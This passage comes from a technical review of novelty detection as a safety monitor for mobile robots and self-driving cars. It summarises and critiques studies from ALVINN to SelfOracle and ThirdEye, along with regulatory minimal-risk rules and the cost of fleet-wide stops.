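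The filter needs a reliable measurement of where the obstacles are and a model of how the robot moves, rather than a novelty score. It fails around glass because the laser passes through, and Compton and colleagues covered a glass door and window with cardboard in one trial. It also protects only against the dangers its designers describe. An occupancy grid may keep a robot away from a wall, but it does not show that a puddle is slippery or that a police officer is signalling the robot to stop.

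Sinha and colleagues raise the related objection that filters typically assume the machine knows its position, or at least how large the error could be. If only a learned vision system can supply the position, the filter fails when the vision system does, so the machine needs a way to detect that failure. A drone that relies on a camera therefore needs a novelty detector more than a humanoid with a working laser scanner does.

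### The cost of stopping

Even a successful stop can create a hazard. A stationary car may block an ambulance or be hit from behind. If the same condition affects a whole fleet, many vehicles may stop at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across much of the city, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Waymo's statement, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Waymo said it would give its vehicles more information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

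Waymo does not attribute these stops to a novelty detector, but any fallback that relies on remote help could cause a similar queue. Ten workers who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute, which is ample if the vehicles have unrelated problems. If 100 vehicles request help at the same moment, the last one waits five minutes. Engineers therefore have to plan for simultaneous alarms as well as the daily average.

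### Rules for leaving the operational design domain

Regulators use the term minimal risk condition for the stable state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip safely. The vehicle usually does this by stopping, preferably out of the way of traffic.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver remains available. When the car is about to leave the conditions in which the system may operate, the system must prompt the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the prompt. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². The system may start the manoeuvre immediately if there is a severe fault, and a separate emergency manoeuvre deals with imminent collisions.

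A car that held 130 km/h for ten seconds would travel about 361 metres before it began to slow and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². This procedure suits a gradual change, such as the approaching end of a motorway, but is far too slow for an unfamiliar object in the lane.

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires vehicles that need no driver on board to recognise the limits of their systems. When such a vehicle reaches those limits, or the edge of its approved operating area, it must enter a minimal risk condition by itself, which means stopping in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on.

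Neither law requires a novelty detector. Hodge and colleagues observe that recognising when a system has left its operational design domain (ODD) is not simple in complex surroundings and takes monitoring techniques such as out-of-distribution detection. Even a vehicle that recognised every such exit could meet conditions inside its ODD that its training data barely cover. The duty to stop would not apply there, even though the learned controller might be unreliable.

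## Novelty detection in visual navigation

Engineers first put novelty detectors on mobile robots for inspection work, where the detector flagged anything unusual but did not affect how the robot drove. Later systems used the novelty score to limit speed, choose a route or trigger a recovery manoeuvre. The definition of "familiar" also changed, from anything the robot had passed often enough to terrain that a robot had walked across or scenes that a person had driven through successfully.

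### A robot that got used to corridors

In *Detecting Novel Features of an Environment Using Habituation*, Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro (2000) tested a novelty detector on a Nomad 200 robot in the corridors of the University of Manchester. The robot followed the wall using infrared sensors, while the detector used 16 sonar sensors, which measure distance with sound. About every 10 cm, the detector received each sonar sensor's average reading over the stretch just travelled.

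It compared them with a self-organising map, a grid of 10 by 10 nodes that each store a typical pattern of 16 numbers. The node closest to the new pattern wins, and the detector moves it and its eight neighbours a quarter of the way towards that pattern. Each node also has an output strength y, which starts at 1 and falls as the node keeps winning. This imitates habituation, in which an animal responds less and less to a repeated stimulus. The rule is

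τ dy/dt = α(1 − y) − S,

where S is 1 for the winner and its neighbours, α is 1.05, and τ is 3.33 for the winner and 14.3 for the neighbours. Ten wins reduce a node's strength to about 0.09, while ten updates as a neighbour reduce it only to about 0.50. It never falls below 0.048. The winner's strength is the novelty score, so a novel reading is one that the robot has rarely or never had before.

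The robot drove along 10 metres of corridor several times, alternating between runs in which the detector learned and runs in which it only produced scores. The table gives each run's total score, after subtracting the minimum of 0.048 per reading.

| Situation | Total novelty |
|---|---|
| Corridor A, first run | 9.17 |
| Corridor A, after three learning runs | 0.30 |
| Corridor A with a door opened | 1.44 |
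| The same open door, after two more learning runs | 0.01 |
| Corridor B, similar to A | 3.38 |
| Corridor C, wider and with a glass wall | 9.68 |
| Corridor B, after training in a large open space instead | 27.09 |

The highest scores in corridor B came at a doorway. The researchers inspected it and found that it was set deeper into the wall than the doorways in corridor A.

The open door also shows a limitation. To stop the robot from driving through it, the researchers blocked the doorway with a cardboard box that was tall enough for the infrared sensors to detect but did not show up on the sonar. The detector therefore had no information about the obstacle blocking the robot's path.

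A map with a fixed number of nodes can also fill up, after which it loses old patterns or classifies new ones as familiar. Marsland later proposed the "grow when required" (GWR) network, which adds a node when the closest node matches the input poorly and has already been the closest match many times. Other inspection robots used this network with colour cameras, which provide far more detail than sonar.

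All these detectors learn from whatever the robot passes. This suits an inspection robot, which should report an open door once and then move on. Such learning is less suitable for a safety mechanism, because after a few runs the detector would also treat an open lift shaft as familiar.

### An off-road vehicle and a fence

In *Online Learning Techniques for Improving Robot Navigation in Unfamiliar Domains*, Sofman (2010) developed a novelty detector for Crusher, a large driverless off-road vehicle. Crusher's perception system used lasers and cameras to describe each piece of terrain by 49 features, from which it estimated how difficult the terrain would be to cross. The detector used the same features to look for terrain that the perception system might misjudge.

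It stores examples of terrain and adds up their similarity to each new input x:

f(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / σ²).

This sum measures familiarity, so the terrain is novel if f(x) is below a threshold γ. The detector then adds x to its stored examples. Sofman used σ² = 0.9. If γ were 0.5, one stored example at a distance of 1 would contribute 0.33 and leave the terrain novel, but two would make it familiar. Seven examples at a distance of 1.5 would also make it familiar, although none is much like the new terrain.

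The detector keeps a limited number of examples and checks them one by one until the sum reaches γ. It then moves the last example it checked to the front of the list. Most terrain resembles something the vehicle has just passed, so the sum usually reaches γ quickly. If the detector runs out of time, it treats the terrain as novel, so a slow computer causes false alarms instead of missed hazards.

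Many of the 49 features were noisy or redundant, which made distances in feature space unreliable. Sofman therefore applied multiple discriminant analysis to labelled examples of four types of terrain (open ground, rocks, bushes and barrels) to find the three combinations of features that best separated them. He expected these combinations to separate known types from new ones too. In a test with other man-made objects, including vehicles, poles and human-sized figures, this method worked better than PCA at every false alarm rate. The new objects overlapped most with barrels, which have similar smooth surfaces and colours.

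Sofman then ran the detector on data recorded during an outdoor drive, starting with no stored examples. It flagged the first bushes, the first barrels, a ditch and a pile of rocks, and stopped flagging similar objects as they reappeared. Late in the drive, it also flagged a long chain-link fence. The perception system had no experience of such fences and rated this one as much easier to cross than it was, although the fence was more dangerous than any of the bushes.

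However, it flagged only the beginning of the fence. The later parts resembled the examples it had just stored, so they no longer counted as novel, even though nothing had corrected the perception system's mistake. Sofman proposes that a person confirm that the vehicle can handle the new terrain or demonstrate how to do so. Without that step, the alarm is useful only if the vehicle responds to it the first time.

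Sofman also developed a version for vehicles that repeat the same route, such as patrol vehicles. It compares each place with a recording from an earlier drive, so a new barrel in the road raises an alarm even if the vehicle has passed hundreds of barrels elsewhere. He tested it on 17 pairs of drives, adding objects such as cones, cars and mannequins before the second drive. The system detected 84% of the changed volume with a false alarm rate of about 18%, but this required first grouping neighbouring points into objects, which was too slow for real-time use. Without the grouping, the false alarm rate was 35% at the same detection rate.

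### Driving faster in familiar places

Richter and Roy connected a novelty detector to a planner so that a robot with a camera could drive fast where its training applied and cautiously elsewhere. They were studying how fast a robot should drive towards space it cannot yet observe, such as the far side of a corner. Most planners keep the robot within the part of the map it has already observed. This is safe but slow, because the robot must always be able to stop before the unknown part begins.

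Richter's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning* (2017), replaces this rule with a learned estimate of the probability that a movement will end in a collision. Many corridors continue predictably after a bend, so a robot with experience of similar corridors can take the bend faster. An early version, which did not use raw camera images, drove up to twice as fast as conventional planners without colliding.

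That version used Bayesian estimates, which have a form of novelty detection built in because they return to a cautious starting assumption whenever relevant examples are lacking. For example, the starting assumption might be worth ten imaginary attempts at a manoeuvre, nine of which ended in a collision. The estimated probability of a collision is then 9/10 in a place unlike any in the robot's training data, and 9/200, or 4.5%, in a place similar to those where it recorded 190 attempts without a collision.

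A deep network that predicts collisions directly from camera images does not keep such a count, so Richter and Roy added an autoencoder to recognise novel images. The complete system works as follows:

1. The autoencoder scores the current camera image.
2. If the image is familiar, the planner uses the network's collision predictions to choose a movement.
3. If the image is novel, the robot ignores the network and reverts to the safe prior behaviour.
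4. The robot continues to collect images as it drives and labels them itself.
5. The new data go into the training set, so that similar places become familiar.

A robot can produce such labels in hindsight. Once it has rounded a corner, it has seen the space that was hidden and can work out which movements would have hit something. It can therefore learn to predict collisions without crashing and without anyone labeling the images. This also avoids the problem with Sofman's fence, because the collision predictor learns from the new place at the same time as the detector.

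In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50% faster than the safe baseline. In novel ones, it reverted to the prior behaviour. The extra speed requires considerable confidence in the network, because braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot travelling 50% faster needs 2.25 times the distance to brake. If the baseline can only just stop within the space it has observed, the faster robot needs unobserved space to stop.

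### Deployment "in arbitrary environments"

Richter and Roy conclude that their approach makes it possible to deploy a learned system "in arbitrary environments", without concern for whether it has had the right training. This is clearly true at the start. According to Richter, the system can begin with no training, in which case every image is novel, so the robot always uses the prior behaviour and is exactly as safe as the baseline.

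After training, the claim depends on the autoencoder flagging every image on which the network would make a dangerous mistake. Rausch and colleagues found with unfamiliar digits that autoencoders do not do this reliably. A miss is also more serious than it would be without the network, because the robot is travelling faster, and a collision at 1.5 times the speed has 2.25 times the energy.

An autoencoder also scores only the image, but a collision depends on the movement too. If the training data from a corridor contained only gentle turns, a sharp turn at high speed would be new to the network even though the corridor looks familiar.

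The claim also depends on the prior behaviour being safe everywhere. A planner that stays within observed free space is safe only if its sensor measures that space correctly. Glass can look like open air to a laser scanner, and a scanner that measures a horizontal slice of the room may miss a staircase going down. A detector that correctly flags a glass lobby as novel would then hand control to a behaviour that drives into the glass.

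The approach can therefore make a robot about as safe as its baseline in any place that the detector recognises as novel. This is useful, particularly because the robot can improve over time, but it is weaker than safe deployment in any environment. At first nearly all of the risk comes from the prior behaviour, but as the robot learns, more of it comes from novelties that the detector misses.

### Terrain that has already held the robot

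In *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection*, Wellhausen, Ranftl and Hutter (2020) score small patches of the image so that a robot can plan a path around the unfamiliar ones. An alarm for the whole image would not show which way is safe. A depth camera gives the position of each patch, and the software enters the results in a two-dimensional map for the path planner.

The training data came from about 2.5 hours of a person steering ANYmal, a four-legged robot, through a park, a forest and farmland. The software automatically cut out 10,000 32-by-32-pixel image patches of terrain the robot had walked on. Familiar terrain has therefore already held the robot's weight, which is much better evidence of safety than having passed something in a corridor. No one had to label the patches or find examples of dangerous ground.

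The researchers compared three kinds of detector: an autoencoder, Deep SVDD (which maps familiar inputs into a small sphere) and a normalising flow. They applied the flow to a short list of features instead of raw pixels. The flow worked best when the features came from a pretrained autoencoder and stayed fixed while the flow learned their distribution. When the features could change during this stage, the likelihood of the training data went up but the detector often became worse. They suggest that the network had simplified its task by ignoring part of the input.

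Besides colour and depth, they also tried two other inputs: depth converted into horizontal and vertical distances, and surface normals, which describe the direction each piece of ground faces. They ran the test in sunshine at a training site for search and rescue teams, using about 500 safe patches and 500 unsafe ones that they had labelled by hand. The table gives average AUROCs over ten training runs for some of the combinations.

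| Input | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD, pretrained, hard boundary | Flow with fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.390 | 0.706 | 0.643 |
| Depth | 0.761 | 0.787 | 0.814 |
| Colour and depth | 0.639 | 0.718 | 0.846 |
| Colour and surface normals | 0.929 | 0.534 | 0.931 |
| Colour, converted depth and surface normals | 0.945 | 0.623 | 0.951 |

The flow achieved the highest score, and Wellhausen and colleagues conclude that flows clearly outperform the other methods. But once the input includes surface normals, the autoencoder is almost as good. In the last row, its AUROC is only 0.006 lower, which is less than the flow's own variation between training runs. The choice of sensor data made a larger difference than the choice between these two methods.

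All the detectors performed poorly with colour alone, and the autoencoder did worse than chance. A concrete wall and an asphalt road have similar textures, so a detector that relies on colour may accept a wall as a familiar surface. Depth distinguishes the wall from the road, but it also makes tall grass look like an obstacle. Colour helps to show that the robot can walk through the grass. The detector still rejected tall vegetation because the training data included only short grass. It also rejected shiny reflections.

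Wellhausen and colleagues count safe terrain as the positive case and report a true positive rate of 43% at a false positive rate of 5% for the flow with colour and ordinary depth. The detector therefore catches 95% of unsafe patches but rejects 57% of safe ones. A robot with this setting would rarely step on dangerous ground, but it would treat more than half of the safe ground as impassable and could easily find no path.

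More varied training data reduced this problem. The researchers started again with only 500 patches and added 500 at a time from new weather conditions. The AUROC improved in every condition, most in rain. The share of safe terrain accepted at the 5% setting also rose considerably in every condition except one with a fire in front of the robot. Patches from rain and twilight improved this share more than patches from sunshine did, even when the test was in sunshine. The AUROC for the fire was high throughout. The detector could mark flames and black smoke as unsafe because neither appeared in the training data.

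The flow took 42.9 milliseconds to process a full image on a small onboard computer, compared with 9.4 for the autoencoder and 4.6 for Deep SVDD. All three are fast enough for a walking robot. A person steered the robot in the recordings, so these results show how well the detector judges terrain, but not how well a robot would navigate with it.

### A novelty score inside the controller

InFeR, by Wang and colleagues, builds the detector into the learned controller. The controller has an encoder, which compresses a camera image o into a code z, and a decoder, which turns the code into a target velocity a. Wang and colleagues retrain both using a method called the variational information bottleneck. The aim is to maximise

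I(A; Z) − β I(Z; O),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The code should reveal as much as possible about the correct action A and as little as possible about the image O, and β sets the balance between the two. Neither term can be computed directly, so training maximises an approximation:

E[log p(a|z)] − β KL[q(z|o) ‖ N(0, I)].

The first term rewards the controller for reproducing the human driver's action. The second keeps the distribution of the code close to a standard Gaussian, as in a VAE. A VAE has to rebuild the whole image from its code, whereas this controller only has to produce the action. Recording the colour of a poster on the wall would increase the KL divergence without improving the steering, so training discourages it. Recording the position of a door frame also increases the KL divergence, but it improves the steering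 enough to justify the increase.

While the robot drives, the method scores each image's novelty by the KL divergence of its code from the Gaussian, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a conformal threshold that varies over time. Wang and colleagues expect unfamiliar images to produce codes far from the Gaussian, although the training objective does not guarantee this. The method adds only two small layers to the controller and needs no examples of failure, but it requires retraining the controller from scratch, which may slightly affect ordinary driving. The success rate stayed at 90% on one of two standard tasks and fell from 90% to 80% on the other.

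### Finding the cause and moving away from it

After an alarm, InFeR estimates which part of the image caused it, using a technique called Grad-CAM. The last layer of the encoder produces a set of feature maps, which are coarse grids that show where the image contains a certain kind of pattern. For feature map k, with activation Aᵏᵢⱼ at position (i, j), Grad-CAM computes the weight

αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ∂KL/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,

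which measures how strongly the pattern raises the novelty score. The heatmap is then

M = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ).

The heatmap is bright wherever the image contains patterns that raise the score. If a pedestrian's leg on the right activates a feature map with a high weight, the right side of the heatmap becomes bright.

The system divides the heatmap into left, centre and right. If the cause is on the left or right, the robot turns away from it. Otherwise, the robot backs up by replaying its recent actions in reverse. If the score is still too high after a fixed number of attempts, the robot stops and calls for help.

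Richter and Roy's robot responds to novelty by driving more cautiously, whereas this one tries to get back to a familiar view. That can free a robot from a cluttered corner, where driving slowly would not help. But backing up by replaying earlier actions is risky, because someone may have stepped into the path since it was clear a few seconds earlier. The robot in the experiments had three cameras with a combined view of 140 degrees, so it could not have seen everything around it.

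### A comparison on 180 recordings

Wang and colleagues first compared InFeR with other detectors on 180 ten-second recordings. All the detectors learned from the same 30 hours of human-controlled driving. Half the test recordings were normal. In the other half, after eight seconds, the camera image went black, the path was blocked, or a moving obstacle appeared close to the robot. A detector succeeded if it flagged any frame from then on.

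Half the recordings came from offices and gardens unlike the training data, so a detector that only reacted to new places would have raised many false alarms.

The other detectors were an autoencoder like Richter and Roy's, a normalising flow based on Wellhausen and colleagues' work, random network distillation (RND), and a VAE with two different scores. InFeR did best by a clear margin when combined with DECISION, a controller that remembers earlier frames. A version for a controller without this memory did less well, probably because a single image contains less evidence that something has gone wrong.

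The KL divergence detected failures better than the reconstruction error, although both scores came from the same trained VAE. Reconstruction-based methods had trouble with paths blocked by obstacles with few visual features, such as plain walls, and raised false alarms for harmless fine texture. Wang and colleagues suggest that the compressed code contains less irrelevant detail than a reconstructed image. They also report that methods trained only on images detected failures about as well as InFeR. Training on actions helped more with locating the cause of a failure. In one example, InFeR highlighted a closed door, while the VAE highlighted the texture of the floor.

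The comparison may be unfair to the flow, because Wang and colleagues tested it on colour images alone, and Wellhausen and colleagues had already found that their flow performed much worse without depth or surface normals. InFeR also made mistakes. It was sensitive to chairs and tables and sometimes raised the alarm before they were a problem.

### Trials on a walking robot

The researchers then tested InFeR on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. They used it with DECISION, which follows paths, and with GNM, which drives towards a place shown in a photograph. They also tested a version with DECISION that ignored the heatmap and chose recovery actions at random. They ran 20 trials for each type of failure, starting the failure after about eight seconds of normal driving. The robot was supposed to call for help when faced with a black image, a dead end or an unreachable goal,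 and to recover by itself in the other cases.

| Failure | DECISION: detected / handled | Random recovery: detected / handled | GNM: detected / handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black camera image | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| Dead end | 20 / 19 | 20 / 15 | not tested |
| Obstacles with a way around | 20 / 15 | 20 / 11 | not tested |
| Moving obstacle close by | 18 / 17 | 18 / 11 | 18 / 14 |
| Unreachable goal | not tested | not tested | 20 / 19 |

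The heatmap was most useful with moving obstacles, where the robot has to turn the right way immediately. With the heatmap, the robot handled 17 of the 18 obstacles it detected, compared with 11 of 18 when it chose a direction at random. If the heatmap made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur only about 4% of the time. The difference for obstacles with a way around (15 against 11) could more easily be due to chance. However, the robot recovered from these faster with the heatmap, taking 7.3 seconds on average instead of 12.1.

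InFeR also failed most often at those obstacles. In some trials, the heatmap highlighted the wrong place, which sent the robot back into the spot it was trying to leave. The rules use only the current heatmap, so the robot can repeat the same mistake. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the system a memory or averaging the heatmap over time.

Both controllers failed to detect two of the 20 moving obstacles. GNM took 8.6 seconds to recover, compared with 2.2 for DECISION. The researchers attribute the slower recovery to a novelty score that falls only gradually after the danger has passed. GNM's feature maps are also coarser, so its heatmap shows an obstacle's position less precisely. Grad-CAM++, a newer version of the heatmap method, located causes more accurately in the recordings, but the robot trials used the original.

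Each of these trials included a failure, so they do not show how often the robot would interrupt a normal journey. A longer drive gives some indication. With InFeR and DECISION, the robot completed a 300-metre route through a cluttered indoor plaza and a park without human help. It got stuck among obstacles, became trapped in a corner and headed towards a type of railing absent from its training data, but recovered each time. This was a demonstration on one route, so it is evidence that the method can work outside short trials, but not of how often it would.

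## Novelty detection in end-to-end driving

An end-to-end driving system uses a single neural network to turn camera images into steering commands. A conventional system has separate programs for finding objects, predicting their movements, planning a path and controlling the car, and engineers can check what each program passes to the next. An end-to-end network doesn't produce these intermediate results, so a novelty monitor has to work from the camera image, the activity inside the network or the steering command. Researchers have built monitors that use each of these, and a system from 1993 used its monitor's score to control a real vehicle.

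### Choosing between networks on the Navlab

Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* adds a novelty score to ALVINN, the network that steered Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab test vehicle. ALVINN received a 30-by-32-pixel image, compressed it in a small layer of hidden units and activated 30 output units that represented steering directions. It learned from several hundred images in about three minutes, while a person drove a quarter to half a mile. With so little training, it could handle only the type of road in those images.

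Pomerleau gave the network 960 extra outputs, one for each pixel of the input image, and trained it to reconstruct the image as well as steer. Both tasks used the same hidden units, which could encode the road edges and lane markings of a familiar type of road, but not all the features of a road with a different number of lanes.

He measured the match between the input image I and the rebuilt image R by their correlation,

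ρ(I, R) = (⟨IR⟩ − ⟨I⟩⟨R⟩) / (σ_I σ_R),

where ⟨ ⟩ is an average over the pixels and σ is a standard deviation. The reconstruction error is 1 − ρ. Suppose three pixels have brightnesses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the network rebuilds them as 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Every value is wrong, but the correlation is 1 and the error is zero. Pomerleau chose this measure because the brightness and contrast of both images can vary even on a familiar road. It also means that an evenly darkened copy of a road image does not count as a bad match.

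He tested the score on a quarter-mile drive that began on a one-lane road, passed an intersection and ended on a two-lane street. The steering error, which is the difference between the network's turn and a person's, had a correlation of 0.92 with the reconstruction error. This is a strong result for one short drive, but much of it could come from the contrast between the two types of road. Any score that was low on the one-lane road and high on the two-lane street would have correlated with the steering error to some extent.

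The Navlab used the score to set its speed, driving faster when the network rebuilt the image more accurately. When its map showed a junction ahead, a sharp rise in the error confirmed that the vehicle had reached it. The system could also run several networks at once, each trained on a different type of road, and steer with the one that rebuilt the current image best. In this way the Navlab drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 mph.

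The fallback here was another learned controller, which helps only if one of the networks has learned the current type of road. Pomerleau notes that the score can also show when none of them has, because it measures each network's reliability separately instead of just ranking the networks.

Pomerleau attributed the method's success to the small number of hidden units and the narrow training. A larger network trained on many roads might also rebuild an unfamiliar one well. He saw another possible problem in using the same hidden units for steering and reconstruction, because rebuilding the image forces them to encode details irrelevant to steering. He had observed no harm from this, but suggested giving each task its own hidden units if harm appeared. He did not know whether the reconstruction error would still predict steering errors with separate units.

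### Steering as one variable in an autoencoder

In *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection* (2018), Amini, Schwarting and colleagues also trained one network to steer and rebuild its input. Their encoder turns a colour image of 66 by 200 pixels into a code of 25 numbers, each with a mean and a standard deviation. They trained one of these numbers to match the curvature of the car's path, which serves as the steering command. The other 24 can represent whatever helps the decoder rebuild the image, and some came to represent lane markings, other vehicles and the weather without labels.

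The network minimises

L = 0.033 L_steer + 0.1 L_image + 0.001 L_KL,

where L_steer is the mean squared error in the curvature, L_image is the average absolute difference between the original and rebuilt images, and L_KL keeps the code close to a standard Gaussian. Amini and colleagues chose the weights so that no term would dominate. They tried codes of 15 to 400 numbers, and 25 gave the best fit with realistic images.

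Combining the tasks made the steering predictions slightly less accurate on new images. On held-out data, the steering loss was about 4.4, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary network of almost the same design. The researchers equate the result to a mean error of only 1.4 degrees in the steering-wheel angle. The two networks had almost the same loss on their training data, so the autoencoder learned the recorded steering about as well as the ordinary network.

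To compute the novelty score, the system draws 20 codes from the encoder's distribution and decodes each into an image. For every pixel p, it calculates the mean m and standard deviation s of the 20 decoded values. The score is

D(x) = average over all pixels of |xₚ − mₚ| / sₚ.

Suppose the decoded images have a standard deviation of 0.01 at a pixel on the road, and their mean is wrong by 0.05. That pixel contributes 5 to the score. At a pixel on the edge of a passing car, where the standard deviation is 0.1, an error of 0.2 contributes only 2. The score therefore gives less weight to errors in parts of the image that are hard to rebuild.

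However, this tolerance can hide novelty. If an unfamiliar image makes the decoded versions vary twice as much while the errors stay the same, the score halves. The researchers found the greatest variation around nearby vehicles, on the distant horizon and in snow beside the road, because 25 numbers cannot store such details. Errors around other vehicles therefore count for less, although a strange object there may matter to the driver.

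### Night driving and faulty cameras

The data came from about four hours of driving in and around Boston in a Toyota Prius, with three-quarters used for training and the rest for testing. The researchers kept only the parts where the car stayed in its lane. Like DAVE-2's engineers, they added off-centre views with steering commands that would bring the car back to the centre.

One detector used a network trained on daytime images, with the threshold set at the 95th percentile of the novelty scores on the training set. It flagged 97% of frames recorded at night and every frame from periods when the camera set the white balance incorrectly, a common fault in that type of sensor.

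These detection rates are high, but both tests are easy. Night changes the brightness of nearly the whole image, so a much simpler detector could probably have recognised most of the same frames. The threshold also came from the autoencoder's training images, so unseen daytime images may well exceed it more than 5% of the time. Amini and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate for such images, or how badly the network steered on the flagged night frames. The results therefore show that the score can distinguish day from night, but not that it can detect bad steering.

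Steering errors did correlate with another signal, the uncertainty of the steering prediction. This uncertainty averaged 0.00093 on the images with the most accurate steering and 0.017 on those with the least accurate, about 18 times as much. It also increased on tighter bends, partly because the training data contained few of them and partly because the camera might see less than 10 metres of road on a sharp bend, compared with close to 100 metres on a straight. More recordings would help only with the shortage of data.

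No fallback acted on any of these signals. Amini and colleagues tested the novelty detector only on recorded frames, and their own steering results are a reason to be cautious about such tests. Networks that steered from a sequence of images did well on recorded data but consistently drifted off the road when they controlled a real car, so the team used a single image for steering.

### Training more often on rare scenes

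The same code also helps to correct an imbalance in the training data, most of which shows straight roads. Before each round of training, the system passes every image through the encoder and makes a histogram of each of the 25 numbers. It then keeps an image with a probability proportional to

W(x) = ∏ᵢ 1 / (Qᵢ(x) + α),

where Qᵢ(x) is the share of images whose i-th number falls in the same bar of the histogram as this image's. Suppose two images differ in only one number, and their bars contain 20% and 1% of the data. With α = 0.01, the system is about 10.5 times as likely to keep the rarer image. With α = 1, it is only about 1.2 times as likely.

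Each round used half the images, and the training loss fell to 20 after about half as many steps as usual. Resampling deals with scenes that are rare in the recordings. It cannot create images of night driving if the data contain none, and the novelty detector is meant for such missing scenes. Amini and colleagues report faster and more efficient training, but they did not test whether the network trained on resampled data made fewer dangerous mistakes on the road.

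### Predicting crashes in a simulator

Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella designed SelfOracle to predict crashes and departures from the road, and tested it on that task. SelfOracle's autoencoder shares only its training images with the steering network, so engineers can add it to an existing car without retraining that network.

The researchers tested it on three simulated tracks with three steering networks: DAVE-2, a simpler one called Epoch, and Chauffeur, which uses features from the previous 100 images. Each network drove two laps of each track in sunshine and under seven changes of light and weather, for a total of 72 simulations. Rain ranged from 100 to 10,000 simulated drops a second, and a full cycle of weather or daylight took 60 seconds.

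After a crash or a departure from the road, the simulator put the car back on the track and the drive continued. The researchers ignored the next 60 frames, a little over five seconds, so that the restart would not count for or against the detector. They calculated all the scores from the recordings afterwards, and no alarm slowed or stopped the car.

The table compares five ways of rebuilding images with DeepRoad (last row), an older method that measures the distance to training images. The simple autoencoder has one hidden layer, the deep one has five, and the convolutional one processes small patches of the image. The fourth method is a variational autoencoder (VAE), and the fifth is an LSTM, a network with a memory, which predicts the current frame from earlier ones. All six methods have thresholds meant to give 5% false alarms in familiar conditions.

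| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, familiar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.924 | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 55.9% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 3.6% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| LSTM | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 32.7% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

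The VAE caught the most failures, with the simple autoencoder close behind. The LSTM had the second-highest AUROC but missed more than 90% of failures. Its threshold was clearly too high, because it raised no false alarms in familiar conditions, where the target rate was 5%. The distribution used to set the threshold apparently fit the LSTM's errors poorly. An engineer who chose a detector by AUROC and set its threshold this way could end up with one that almost never raises an alarm.

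DeepRoad extracts features with a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and compresses them to three numbers. The original code was unavailable, so the researchers wrote their own version, which averages the distances to the nearest 500 of 3,000 training images. It took about 45 milliseconds per image, compared with 3 for the autoencoders. The result is weak evidence against distance scores in general, because the researchers did not test the original code and three numbers may be too few to describe a road.

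### The same detector with a better driver

The quality of the steering network also affects how useful the alarms are. The next table gives the VAE's results with each network at the same setting.

| Steering network | Windows before a failure | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 196 of 2,470 | 76.0% | 13.4% | 32.9% |
| Epoch | 209 of 2,492 | 75.6% | 14.5% | 32.3% |
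| Chauffeur | 121 of 4,213 | 81.0% | 9.6% | 20.0% |

Chauffeur had the best detection rate and the lowest false alarm rate, but only one alarm in five was correct because Chauffeur failed less often, leaving fewer failures to predict. A detector that uses only the image gives the same rain the same score, even when a better network is driving and the rain is less dangerous. As a controller improves, engineers may need to raise the threshold or use a score that takes the controller into account.

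SelfOracle's ability to predict a failure fell only slightly as the required warning time increased to about six seconds. The researchers found this surprising and advise caution. Conditions in their simulator change gradually, and six seconds is only a tenth of the weather cycle, so the rain six seconds before a crash is much like the rain during it. The detector may have recognised dangerous weather early without detecting anything specific about the coming accident. It might not give as much warning of an object that suddenly appears in the road.

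### Attention maps and uncertainty

SelfOracle can miss failures caused by a badly trained steering network, because the images may look familiar until the crash. In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for unusual attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect the steering. They reported that ThirdEye predicted 98% of failures up to three seconds ahead, including failures of steering networks with deliberate faults.

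Grewal and colleagues later tested ThirdEye and SelfOracle on the same simulated failures as ensembles and dropout. Ensembles did best overall, but their advantage depends on how early an alarm has to come. The table averages the results over extreme weather, milder weather and faulty networks. Each cell gives the share of alarms that were correct, then the detection rate.

| Detector | 1 second before failure | 2 seconds before | 3 seconds before |
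|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 81% / 100% | 81% / 97% | 71% / 84% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 84% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 39% / 98% | 38% / 95% | 34% / 83% |
| SelfOracle | 67% / 94% | 60% / 79% | 53% / 64% |
| ThirdEye | 25% / 93% | 25% / 89% | 24% / 82% |

The cars drove at 30 mph, or about 13.4 metres a second. At that speed, a car that starts braking after half a second and slows at 6 m/s² needs about 22 metres to stop. A one-second warning gives it only 13 metres, so many of the alarms in the first column would come too late for a full stop. Two seconds are enough on a dry road. If rain halves the braking force, the car needs about 37 metres, or nearly three seconds of warning. Even the large ensemble missed 16% of failures that far ahead, and SelfOracle missed 36%.

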